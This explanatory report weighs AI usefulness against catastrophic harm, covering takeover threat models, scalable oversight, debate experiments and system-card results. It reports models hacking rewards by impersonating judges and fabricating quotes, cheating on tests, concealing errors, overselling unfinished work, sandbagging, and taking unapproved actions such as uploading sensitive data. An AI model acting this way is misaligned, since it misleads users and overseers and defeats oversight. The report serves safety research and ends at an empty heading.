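# Getting useful work from AI models and limiting catastrophic harm: shared methods, conflicts and priorities

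## Two goals for one model: good work and no catastrophe

Developers of large AI models want them to do valuable work, such as writing software or running scientific analyses, and never to cause a disaster. The abilities that make a model useful can also make it dangerous. Knowledge of biology that helps one person design a vaccine could help another design a pathogen, and a model that can maintain a company's servers unsupervised could also wreck them. Usefulness here means the quality, quantity and speed of a deployed model's work. Catastrophic harm means harm too large or too lasting to repair, such as mass casualties or a takeover, in which AI systems gain power that humans cannot take back.

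Most of these models are large language models. A developer first trains the model to predict the text in an enormous collection, then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many models write out reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call that text the chain of thought. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and carries a task through many steps by itself.

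Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better tools or further training, which directly makes it more useful. Catastrophic harm has two main sources: misuse, where people do harm with a model that does what they ask, and misalignment, where the model pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned otherwise. Misalignment can be mundane, as when a model flatters its users because flattery scored well in training. The version that worries safety researchers most is scheming, where a model hides its aims and acts strategically against its overseers.

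### What solving the problem would require

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith includes both goals in his definition of success in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025). Developers have solved the problem if they build superintelligent agents, avoid a takeover, and become able to safely elicit the agents' main benefits. Superintelligent agents are systems far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Carlsmith prefers the term "loss of control" to "takeover" because many systems with different goals and no common plan could disempower humans as thoroughly as a single system that planned to.

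The definition does not require a model to share human values in full, or to be trustworthy with unlimited power. Some losses are acceptable, because the definition covers only the "main" benefits. Carlsmith's longer notes from 2024, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, allow for systems that run 10% slower, or for some delay. The benefits also need only be available, so the condition still holds if people could use a model to cure cancer but choose not to. Carlsmith calls an outcome with no takeover and no benefits "costly non-failure", and he would accept it if the alternative were a serious risk of takeover.

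Carlsmith's account of rogue AI does not cover misuse. If a doomsday cult builds an AI system to destroy the world and the system tries to do so, he does not count it as having gone rogue, because its makers intended what it did. This is a reasonable way to isolate a technical problem, but catastrophic harm also includes misuse, which relates to usefulness differently. A model that helps a poisoner is doing what its user wants, so better elicitation cannot correct the problem and may well make it worse.

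Elicitation also requires that the model already have the ability. In his 2024 notes, Carlsmith distinguishes getting a capability into a model, which is ordinary AI development, from getting it out. He admits that it is a little fuzzy what it means for a capability to be "in" a model if nobody can get the model to use it. One test is whether some input exists on which the model would do the task, perhaps after a small amount of extra training. Another is whether the model would do the task if it tried. The second test applies only to systems that can be said to try, and Carlsmith adopts it because he is writing about planning agents.

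### Ranking the model's options

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith gives the current form of the definition. It applies to a system that makes plans, acts on them, and has aims in the outside world that extend far enough ahead for power to be useful. It has little bearing on a model that merely completes text. For agents that fit the description, he turns the definition into a condition on their choices.

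Some of an agent's options involve seizing power in ways nobody intended, and others don't. An agent that picks the option it ranks highest will not attempt a takeover if it ranks its best non-takeover option above its best takeover option. The takeover option's rank depends on how much the agent values the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it (such as lying or killing), how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

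Usefulness further requires that the agent prefer doing the wanted work in the wanted way to every other harmless option, including doing it badly, doing a different task, or doing nothing. When both requirements hold, the wanted work is the agent's top option overall.

Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at −50 and its best harmless option at 10. An attempt with probability *p* of success is then worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) to the agent, which exceeds 10 once *p* passes 0.4. Developers can prevent the attempt by making success less likely, which Carlsmith calls option control, or by changing what the agent values, which he calls motivation control. Now suppose the harmless option worth 10 is hasty work that only looks finished, and careful work is worth 8. With *p* below 0.4, the agent won't attempt a takeover, but its users still get poor work. If training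 raises the value of careful work to 12, users get careful work and the takeover threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.41. Making the agent more useful can therefore improve safety a little, but in this example it doesn't replace safety work.

The condition can also hold by luck. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants to make apples and whose users happen to want apples too. If the users switch to wanting oranges, the AI will keep making apples. He therefore thinks it is more robust for the system to be motivated, at least in part, by some model of what people want.

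A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's scheme, objected that such systems would probably value the harmless option at very close to zero, because their values would hardly overlap with those of humans. Setting that value to zero in the invented case lowers the threshold from 40% to 33%, which is worse but hardly decisive. It would be decisive if a failed attempt left the agent no worse off, or if success were almost certain. Carlsmith agrees that if an agent can take over easily and by many routes, its dislike of particular steps and of failure hardly matters, and the only question left is whether it would rather have the power.

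### Why the two failures differ

An agent that fails the usefulness requirement while meeting the safety requirement produces disappointing work. As Carlsmith's notes point out, nobody is dead or disempowered. Developers can look at what went wrong, change the training and try again. A takeover allows no second attempt. (Nor does the worst sort of misuse: nobody can recall a released pathogen.)

Testing widens the gap between the two goals. A developer who wants better code can inspect a thousand bad attempts. But as Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, developers can't directly check whether a model would turn down a real chance of taking over without giving it one. They must instead infer how it would behave in dangerous situations from how it behaves in safe ones, and the inference has to be right the first time it matters. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without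 room for mistakes". He doesn't think it is hopeless in principle. He is quite sure, for example, that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. The inference is harder with AI, partly because a scheming model could deliberately behave well in tests.

Power helps with nearly any goal, so agents with very different aims might all have some reason to seek it, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence. Carlsmith finds no similar reason to expect harmless underperformance by default, because slack work brings an agent no extra power. The exception is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. If it does this as part of a plan to gain power, the poor work belongs with the takeover option rather than with harmless underperformance.

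The asymmetry is reassuring only if somebody notices the poor work within a reasonable time, a condition Carlsmith states himself. For many tasks that is doubtful, so he asks whether people can check the desired work from its output and whether feedback based on such checks is enough to get the model to produce it.

He also makes an exception for work that safety depends on, where a failure of elicitation is as irreversible as a failure of safety. Suppose developers ask a model for research on how to prevent takeovers, the research contains a serious flaw, and they rely on it. A takeover could follow even if that model had no intention of taking over.

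### Why neither goal can wait for the other

Carlsmith explains that the hard part of making a model safe comes with useful work, so developers can't easily solve safety first and leave usefulness for later. A model that is isolated or confined to a narrow chore may never have a dangerous option. The more people want from a model, especially work that gives it real power over the world, the wider the range of situations in which it must behave safely. Developers may therefore learn little about the model they mean to deploy from a method that is adequate for an isolated one. Safety methods must also leave the model able to do its work. Carlsmith's notes point out that strong inhibitions against gaining resources, for example, would interfere with tasks that legitimately involve gaining some.

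Waiting also has safety drawbacks. Some of the benefits Carlsmith cares about most are what he calls transition benefits, meaning help in getting safely through the arrival of advanced AI. Capable models might help make the next generation safe, deal with risks from careless developers, or improve coordination between governments. A developer that gives up usefulness loses this help, and the effect of its restraint may not last, because others can build what it declined to build.

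The problem with the opposite order, usefulness first and safety afterwards, is that nobody can undo a takeover. In one respect, though, safety should come first. Carlsmith notes that once a model is reliably safe across the relevant situations, developers can learn to elicit its abilities by ordinary trial and error, even in situations that would have been too dangerous before. These conceptual arguments don't establish how much effort each goal needs, but they make it implausible that a developer could finish one goal and then turn to the other.

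### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* divides the problem differently. It calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. All that matters then is the model's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Drafting routine letters is roughly low-stakes, because one bad letter does little harm and retraining can correct the tendency that produced it. In a high-stakes setting, a single act can be decisive, so good average behaviour is not enough.

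Christiano's main claim is that in a low-stakes setting developers need only a good objective, meaning a scoring rule that rewards what people want. When the work changes, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases restores its performance, and the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm. So developers don't need to anticipate every tricky case.

Christiano states the goal formally. Let *T* be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can matter, and *k* the delay, counted in decisions, before new data can influence the model. The model's total shortfall compared with a perfectly aligned model should grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles the permitted shortfall, so the average loss allowed per decision shrinks over time. The product ρ*k* is roughly the damage a model can do before retraining corrects it.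 If one decision can cause mass death, ρ is enormous and the bound is too loose to be useful. Even when the stakes are low, the guarantee rests partly on judgment, because the mathematics covers only convex problems, which exclude neural networks. Christiano relies on heuristic reasons and the experiments he knew of to extend it.

A low-stakes setting can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. If people there cannot understand what their AI systems are doing, those steps can still add up to disaster, even if no single step looks alarming. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that the objective penalizes.

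The distinction only partly matches Carlsmith's between low-stakes and high-stakes failures. Poor elicitation is usually a low-stakes failure and a takeover attempt is a high-stakes one, but poor elicitation can also have the highest stakes when it results in flawed safety research.

### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a model carries out 10,000 tasks and does 7,000 of them well. Each task has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic act, so the chance of at least one catastrophe across all the tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. The developer is considering two methods. Method A would add 1,000 successful tasks without changing the risk. Method B would result in 200 fewer successful tasks but halve the chance of catastrophe on each task.

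| | Tasks done well | Chance of catastrophe over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 7,000 | 9.5% |
| Method A | 8,000 | 9.5% |
| Method B | 6,800 | 4.9% |

A performs much better on average. Choosing B instead means giving up 1,200 successful tasks to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 4.6 percentage points, so B is the better choice only if a catastrophe outweighs roughly 26,000 successful tasks (1,200 / 0.046). B is therefore right by a wide margin if "catastrophe" means thousands of deaths and the tasks are office work, though A would be right if it meant a corrupted spreadsheet.

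Compared with using neither method, B has a much lower threshold to meet, about 4,300 tasks. If the two methods don't interfere with each other, using both gives the developer 7,800 successful tasks at a risk of 4.9%, which is better than the starting point on both measures. Whether a given pair of methods combines this way has to be tested, and it determines the safety–usefulness frontier, which is the best safety obtainable at each level of usefulness.

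The answer depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe per task, which nobody knows well. If that risk is 1 in 10 million, the break-even point for choosing B over A rises from 26,000 tasks to about 2.4 million. Ten thousand tasks without a catastrophe would give a developer almost no evidence about which of the two risks it faced, since even at the higher risk, nine in ten runs of that length would pass without one.

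The assumption that tasks are independent is also strong, and it fits scheming poorly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is a schemer, and that a schemer finds an opening and acts on 1 task in 1,000. Averaged over both possibilities, the chance on the first task is still 1 in 100,000. But a schemer is almost certain to act at least once in 10,000 tasks, so the risk over the whole run is about 1%. Halving the rate at which it finds openings lowers that risk only to 0.99%, so Method B now does almost nothing to reduce it. The developer would do far better with a method that lowers the chance that the model is a schemer.

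## Better feedback on work that people cannot easily check

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people who rate a sample of the model's answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict how they would rate the rest. The method depends on raters who can tell good work from bad. They can't do this reliably on hard-to-check tasks, such as many long proofs and large programs, even with time and effort.

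Random rating mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares the model to a student with a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high marks while knowing they are flawed.

In an invented example, a model answers half its questions correctly. Raters approve 90% of its correct answers, 20% of its plain wrong answers, and 60% of wrong answers that come with a confident, polished argument. Without the polish, they approve 55% of its answers overall. Raising the model's accuracy to 60% would raise approval to 62%. Polishing the wrong answers instead would raise it to 75%, so training on these ratings would favour polish over accuracy. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting the scoring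 instead of doing the task.

Users of such a model get work that is worse than it looks. The same fault also makes dangerous work harder to detect, because a reviewer who misses an accidental flaw in a program will probably miss a deliberate one, and training has rewarded the model for getting flawed work past reviewers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for the effect with human evaluators. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with a limit of 3 minutes per item, and 10 students to judge solutions to programming problems, with a limit of 10 minutes. After RLHF, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and reward, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to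 65.1%.

These numbers are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their own empirical evidence partial, so the size of the effect in people remains unsettled. The argument that training exploits systematic rating errors doesn't depend on the original study, and experiments with AI judges provide clearer evidence for it.

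### Can people check the work, and does checking help?

A developer's options depend on the answers to Carlsmith's two questions: whether people can check the work from its output, and whether feedback based on those checks is enough to get good work.

If the answer to both is yes, rating and retraining should be enough, provided the developer has separately ruled out a takeover attempt. Carlsmith thinks people can check a lot through their own effort, such as whether a cancer cure works. Checking everything a superintelligent system could do would take more than human effort, and people would have to build up to it from work they can already verify. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* calls this "epistemic bootstrapping".

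Sometimes people can check the work but feedback doesn't improve it. The model may be sandbagging, or the developer may have too little of the right data. It can be hard to tell either problem from a lack of ability. But the developer knows that the work is poor, so they can try altering the model's internals or incentives to see whether it improves, and they are less likely to rely on it in a plan for preventing takeover.

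When people can't check the output, they have to verify the process that produced it. A developer might see a model do good work on checkable tasks and infer that it works equally well on others, but that inference fails if the model is scheming. The developer might instead examine the model's internals to establish that it is doing its best, which requires a reliable way of reading them. These approaches only give the developer grounds for believing that the model does good work, and don't make it do so.

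Much therefore depends on whether people can check the output. Scalable oversight is the attempt to use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone.

### Breaking a task into parts

Christiano and two colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018. The method builds feedback for a hard question by combining answers to easier ones, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains. To judge whether a long report is accurate, a person might ask copies of a model whether each source supports the claim it is cited for, whether the calculations are right, and whether the conclusion follows. The person then combines the replies into a verdict on the whole report. Training rewards the model for reaching that verdict directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round.

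The method fails when the parts are no easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some subtasks still require judgments that experts disagree on, such as how much weight to give one experiment. Splitting the task still helps if those judgments are easier than the original one, but the paper calls it an open question how often that is true for the research that matters most to safety.

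Errors also accumulate. If a verdict needs twenty correct sub-answers and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all twenty will be right only 36% of the time. Sub-answers can also share errors, so several may agree only because they rest on the same mistaken assumption.

### Adding a critic

In AI critique, a model produces an answer, a critic assesses it, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides whether it is correct. A developer can use the judge's decision as the reward. But the critic may invent faults, and a judge who can't check its objections may believe them.

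*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The test set was 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers so that the judges could be scored. The stronger model proposed each solution and argued for it, and the weaker model gave the verdict. In the debate condition, the same strong model also acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree, before the verdict. The comparison condition, consultancy, had no critic.

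The critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weak judge, raising macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points, and made no measurable difference in the other two. Macro-F1 weighs performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Where the critic helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. For training, it matters more to avoid accepting wrong solutions than to avoid rejecting right ones, because accepting a wrong solution rewards flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

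In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own after receiving a critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit.

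### Debate as a training method

In the original version of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers. A judge picks a winner, and training rewards that model. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so honest argument becomes the winning strategy. Debate can fail if a debater exploits the judge's biases, or if a dishonest debater makes an argument too tangled for the judge to follow.

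In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a version of debate in which a critic attacks another model's solution. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses an AI judge in place of human raters. The solver, a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers left unchanged.

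In their baseline, the solver wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. For debate, the same model also played a critic, which wrote its critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

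In the baseline, the solver hacked its reward, which kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

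Peak accuracy was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, and they are probably right, because without known answers a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

However, the critic did not become honest. One version of its instructions asked it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for winning votes against the solver, and late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to fabricate quotations from the solver. Adding a round in which the solver could reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Debate training also took more steps and was harder to run.

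Early trials with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline. During training, a solver can probably learn to evade a critic that never improves. Elasky and colleagues did benefit from an untrained critic, but they judged finished answers from a model that was not being trained against the judge.

Mathematics has definite answers, and a critic can point to the line where a proof goes wrong. It is unknown whether debate would keep a judge reliable on questions of value or on open-ended research.

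### Human judges and AI judges

Scalable oversight is meant to help people, so experiments with human judges matter most. Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 participants for five versions of an oversight task (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). The questions covered ten unfamiliar subjects in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about their subject. Each participant chose between two statements, read arguments and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words.

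Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but stayed at about 50% among those with a single adviser, who was assigned either the true or the false statement. Judging by the percentages, the debate group had roughly 90 people. It also started below chance and ten points below the adviser group, so part of its gain may be a return towards chance. The result is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is far too low for dependable supervision.

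Combining judges' votes helped more. When the researchers counted votes in small groups and gave confident participants more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting participants discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. The most confident 28% of individual judgments were right 75% of the time. A developer might use those judgments for training and send the rest for closer review, although this would leave the hardest cases with the least feedback.

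AI judges did less well with the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing. Most of the others showed no significant change. The format may partly explain the difference from Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings. Carro and colleagues made one debater defend the false statement every time, while Elasky's critic could take whichever side it believed. The results suggest that a developer who hopes to replace human raters with cheaper models should test each judge separately, because a method that helps people may make a particular model less accurate.

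### The cost of readable answers

A developer can also train the model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. In a prover–verifier game, a prover learns to write solutions that convince a smaller model, the verifier, while the verifier learns to reject convincing but wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues tried this in 2024 on primary-school mathematics. Their model answered about 60% of problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct, a difference they called a legibility tax.

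*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the work between two models. A solver is trained only for correct answers, and a translator then rewrites its solutions so that the verifier can check them, without changing the answer. On a test set of 1,024 problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained with roughly the older method.

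| Kim and Lee's models | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover that must be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The tax may therefore be largely avoidable, though the comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their single prover wrote no chain of thought before its proof, which may explain some of its poor score. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their training also needs problems with known answers, so its benefits would have to carry over to the hard-to-check tasks that motivate the method.

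A further difficulty for safety is that the translation preserves the solver's answer but not necessarily the reasoning that led to it. That is adequate for checking a sum, but less reassuring when a reviewer wants to know why a model recommended a particular change to a security system.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

These methods all try to improve the feedback, while weak-to-strong training accepts imperfect feedback and relies on the strong model to do better than its teacher. In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the strong model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between the two, even though it was trained only to fit the weak model's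 labels.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The strong ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60, the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels scores 72, and the ceiling is 80, the strong model has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 0.6 of the gap. A value of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels.

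The share of the gap that debate recovers depends on the accuracy used as the floor. Kenton and colleagues report that debate, at 74.7% accuracy, recovered about 45% of the gap between their baseline without a critic (72.6%) and a model trained on the true answers (77.3%). The weak judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems. Measured from there, debate recovers about 76% of the gap and the baseline recovers 56%.

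Theoretical work since 2023 suggests why a student model can outperform its weaker teacher. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the training as eliciting knowledge that the student had already acquired. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove in a simplified mathematical model that earlier training can give the student the start it needs. Its performance then improves until it reaches a limit set by the teacher's bias. If this carries over to real models, systematic errors are again the ones that persist. More labels may not help either. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* cites large-scale experiments in which too many labels from the teacher eventually eliminated the gain.

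In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which chat reply people prefer, and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 0.97 of it, at a cost of about $18,000.

That figure probably overstates the agents' results, because they could submit predictions to the test as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well. Some also found ways to cheat. The best method carried over to new mathematics and coding data, but another top method failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to adapt the method properly.

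Even models trained with better methods do worse on unfamiliar material. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models trained on weak labels. In the training domain, the model trained with the best method matched one trained on correct labels. In new domains, it fell 5.45 points short of models trained on correct labels from those domains. Only 0.23 points of that shortfall came from the weak supervision. The rest came from the change of domain, which also hurt models trained on correct labels.

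In a related approach, easy-to-hard training, developers train models only on easy tasks that people can label correctly. This keeps models from learning raters' mistakes on hard tasks, but it works only if good performance on easy tasks carries over to hard ones.

### Frequent errors and rare acts

Better oversight serves both goals when bad behaviour is frequent enough to appear in the outputs that raters check. Suppose raters examine 5,000 outputs. A fault that affects one output in 20 will appear about 250 times, so catching more of those cases makes the model more useful and gives it less practice at deceiving people. A catastrophic act that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has only about a 5% chance of appearing. Raters would need to examine about 300,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and making them more accurate would not reduce that number.

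Even that calculation assumes that the rated sample resembles deployment, and a scheming model may behave well until it has a real opportunity.

Kenton and colleagues' results are consistent with this limit. In one experiment they told the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction until the solver's accuracy peaked at about the usual level. But the solver openly followed the instruction at first, so the judge had many wrong answers to penalize. The researchers call this a relatively mild test and leave learned misalignment and scheming to later work. Anthropic's recommendations describe a harder case, in which a model is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. Anthropic asks what would make a developer comfortable deploying such a model widely, and favourable ratings of its ordinary work would not be enough.

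Nor does better feedback prevent misuse, since it improves the model's work for every user.

Developers can also check every output during deployment, before anyone acts on it, so they don't have to rely on a sample. The quality of each check then matters a great deal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If those rates are 10% and 5%, a false claim could get through up to 15% of the time. That may be good enough for routine code that someone can patch next week, but it is a large risk for a single decisive act.

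## Cheating, honest reporting and readable reasoning

A model's work is easier to review if the model accurately reports what it did, including the parts it skipped and the rules it broke. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that current models often don't. He had mostly been using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as agents on long, difficult projects. The models oversold their work, left out or played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

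On one small research project, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment, try some variations and be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. Models tended to skip the trickier parts, especially where a reader would not immediately notice the gap. When he asked directly whether the model had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. This is reassuring about outright lying, but it also suggests that the model could have reported the omissions and didn't.

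Greenblatt found that a second copy of the model, acting as reviewer, assessed the work reasonably well in straightforward cases. But reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when he didn't tell them what kind to look for. They sometimes believed, because of the write-up, that the model had achieved something it hadn't, and a run that cheated could get a better review than one that made more real progress.

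He calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and blames it mainly on training that rewards convincing work on hard-to-check tasks. He doesn't think the models have a coherent hidden goal or are sabotaging the work. His evidence is one heavy user's experience, mostly with one company's models, and he admits that he pushes them closer to their limits than most people do. Other users described similar behaviour in the comments. One said that Opus 4.6 regularly broke a program and then claimed, without checking, that the test failure was already there. Another, who runs a security company, said that models listed harmless features of the code when they had no real vulnerability to report.

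Overselling makes a model less useful, and Greenblatt gives two reasons why it is also bad for safety. First, an unusually large share of safety research is hard to check, so overselling harms it more than it harms ordinary AI development. Second, if a model delivers less than it could, a developer needs a more capable model to get the same amount of good work, and more capable models carry more risk.

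### How alarming is it?

An AI company employee replied that he still had reasons for sometimes calling current models "pretty aligned". He accepted Greenblatt's description, and it raised his estimate of how common the problem is. But he doesn't see the worse behaviour that had seemed plausible a few years ago in models this capable, such as strategic power-seeking, scheming, deliberately gaming the training process, covering up mistakes as a strategy, and quietly pushing their own causes in unrelated conversations. He thinks the faults Greenblatt describes are crude learned habits, which are easier to detect and mostly just make the models less useful. He still doesn't think current models are aligned enough to automate alignment research.

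Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but it changed his views less. He thinks that in 2024 he would have given a model of this ability only about a 2% chance of being a schemer, so he had little reason to update when none appeared. He was less confident that no model games its training, because some OpenAI models seemed to have done so with moderate competence. He had also expected companies to train away obvious cheating before releasing a model, and says he was wrong.

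The employee's claim about covering up mistakes was the weakest item on his list. In rare cases, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had tried to conceal errors. He called this terrifying to read, though he believes the final version no longer does it. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks and then tried to hide it, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Developers can't assume that the employee's reassurance extends to newer models, though the finding doesn't refute him, since he was writing about earlier ones.

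Greenblatt expects progress on the visible part of the problem, giving about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks and a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone. He expects it to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about the answer and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

### How often models cheat

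Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. In one common test, the model is given a programming task that it cannot complete honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites Anthropic's result for Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card includes a similar test by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo saw no deceptive actions from GPT-5.5 in its other tests of covert behaviour.

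These two rates measure different faults, so they don't show that Opus 4.7 is less honest than GPT-5.5. Anthropic counted attempts to pass the tests illegitimately, and Apollo counted false statements about the result. A model could cheat and admit it, or it could try honestly, fail, and claim success.

Anthropic also ran its test with an instruction telling the model not to cheat. The blog post *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results for several models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives that model's rates.

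| Model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The default rate was nearly the same across these models. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with 40 attempts per condition. If so, each rate has a standard error of roughly 5 to 8 percentage points, and the difference between 45% and 37.5% could easily be chance. The drop from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is too large to explain that way. A single instruction, which takes very little effort to add, can therefore greatly reduce cheating in at least some models. But it doesn't work reliably. On impossible tasks that required using a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time by default and 31.6% of the time when told not to.

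Models misbehave much less often in ordinary work than in stress tests that use impossible tasks. OpenAI studied coding tasks from its own employees and found that in about 0.25% of them GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives two of OpenAI's examples: uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI describes the absolute number as low, though it would mean about 25 such acts in 10,000 tasks.

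OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, which OpenAI attributes partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". Persistence is valuable in an agent, but it can also lead the agent to ignore restrictions, so training agents to complete tasks may make them more likely to do so.

Developers can make a model report more honestly without making it less capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model is much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported, and that it outperforms Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability tests. Anthropic also noticed that the model tended to reason about how someone would grade its output. The effect on its behaviour seemed modest, but Anthropic considers the trend worth watching.

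### Cheating makes usefulness hard to measure

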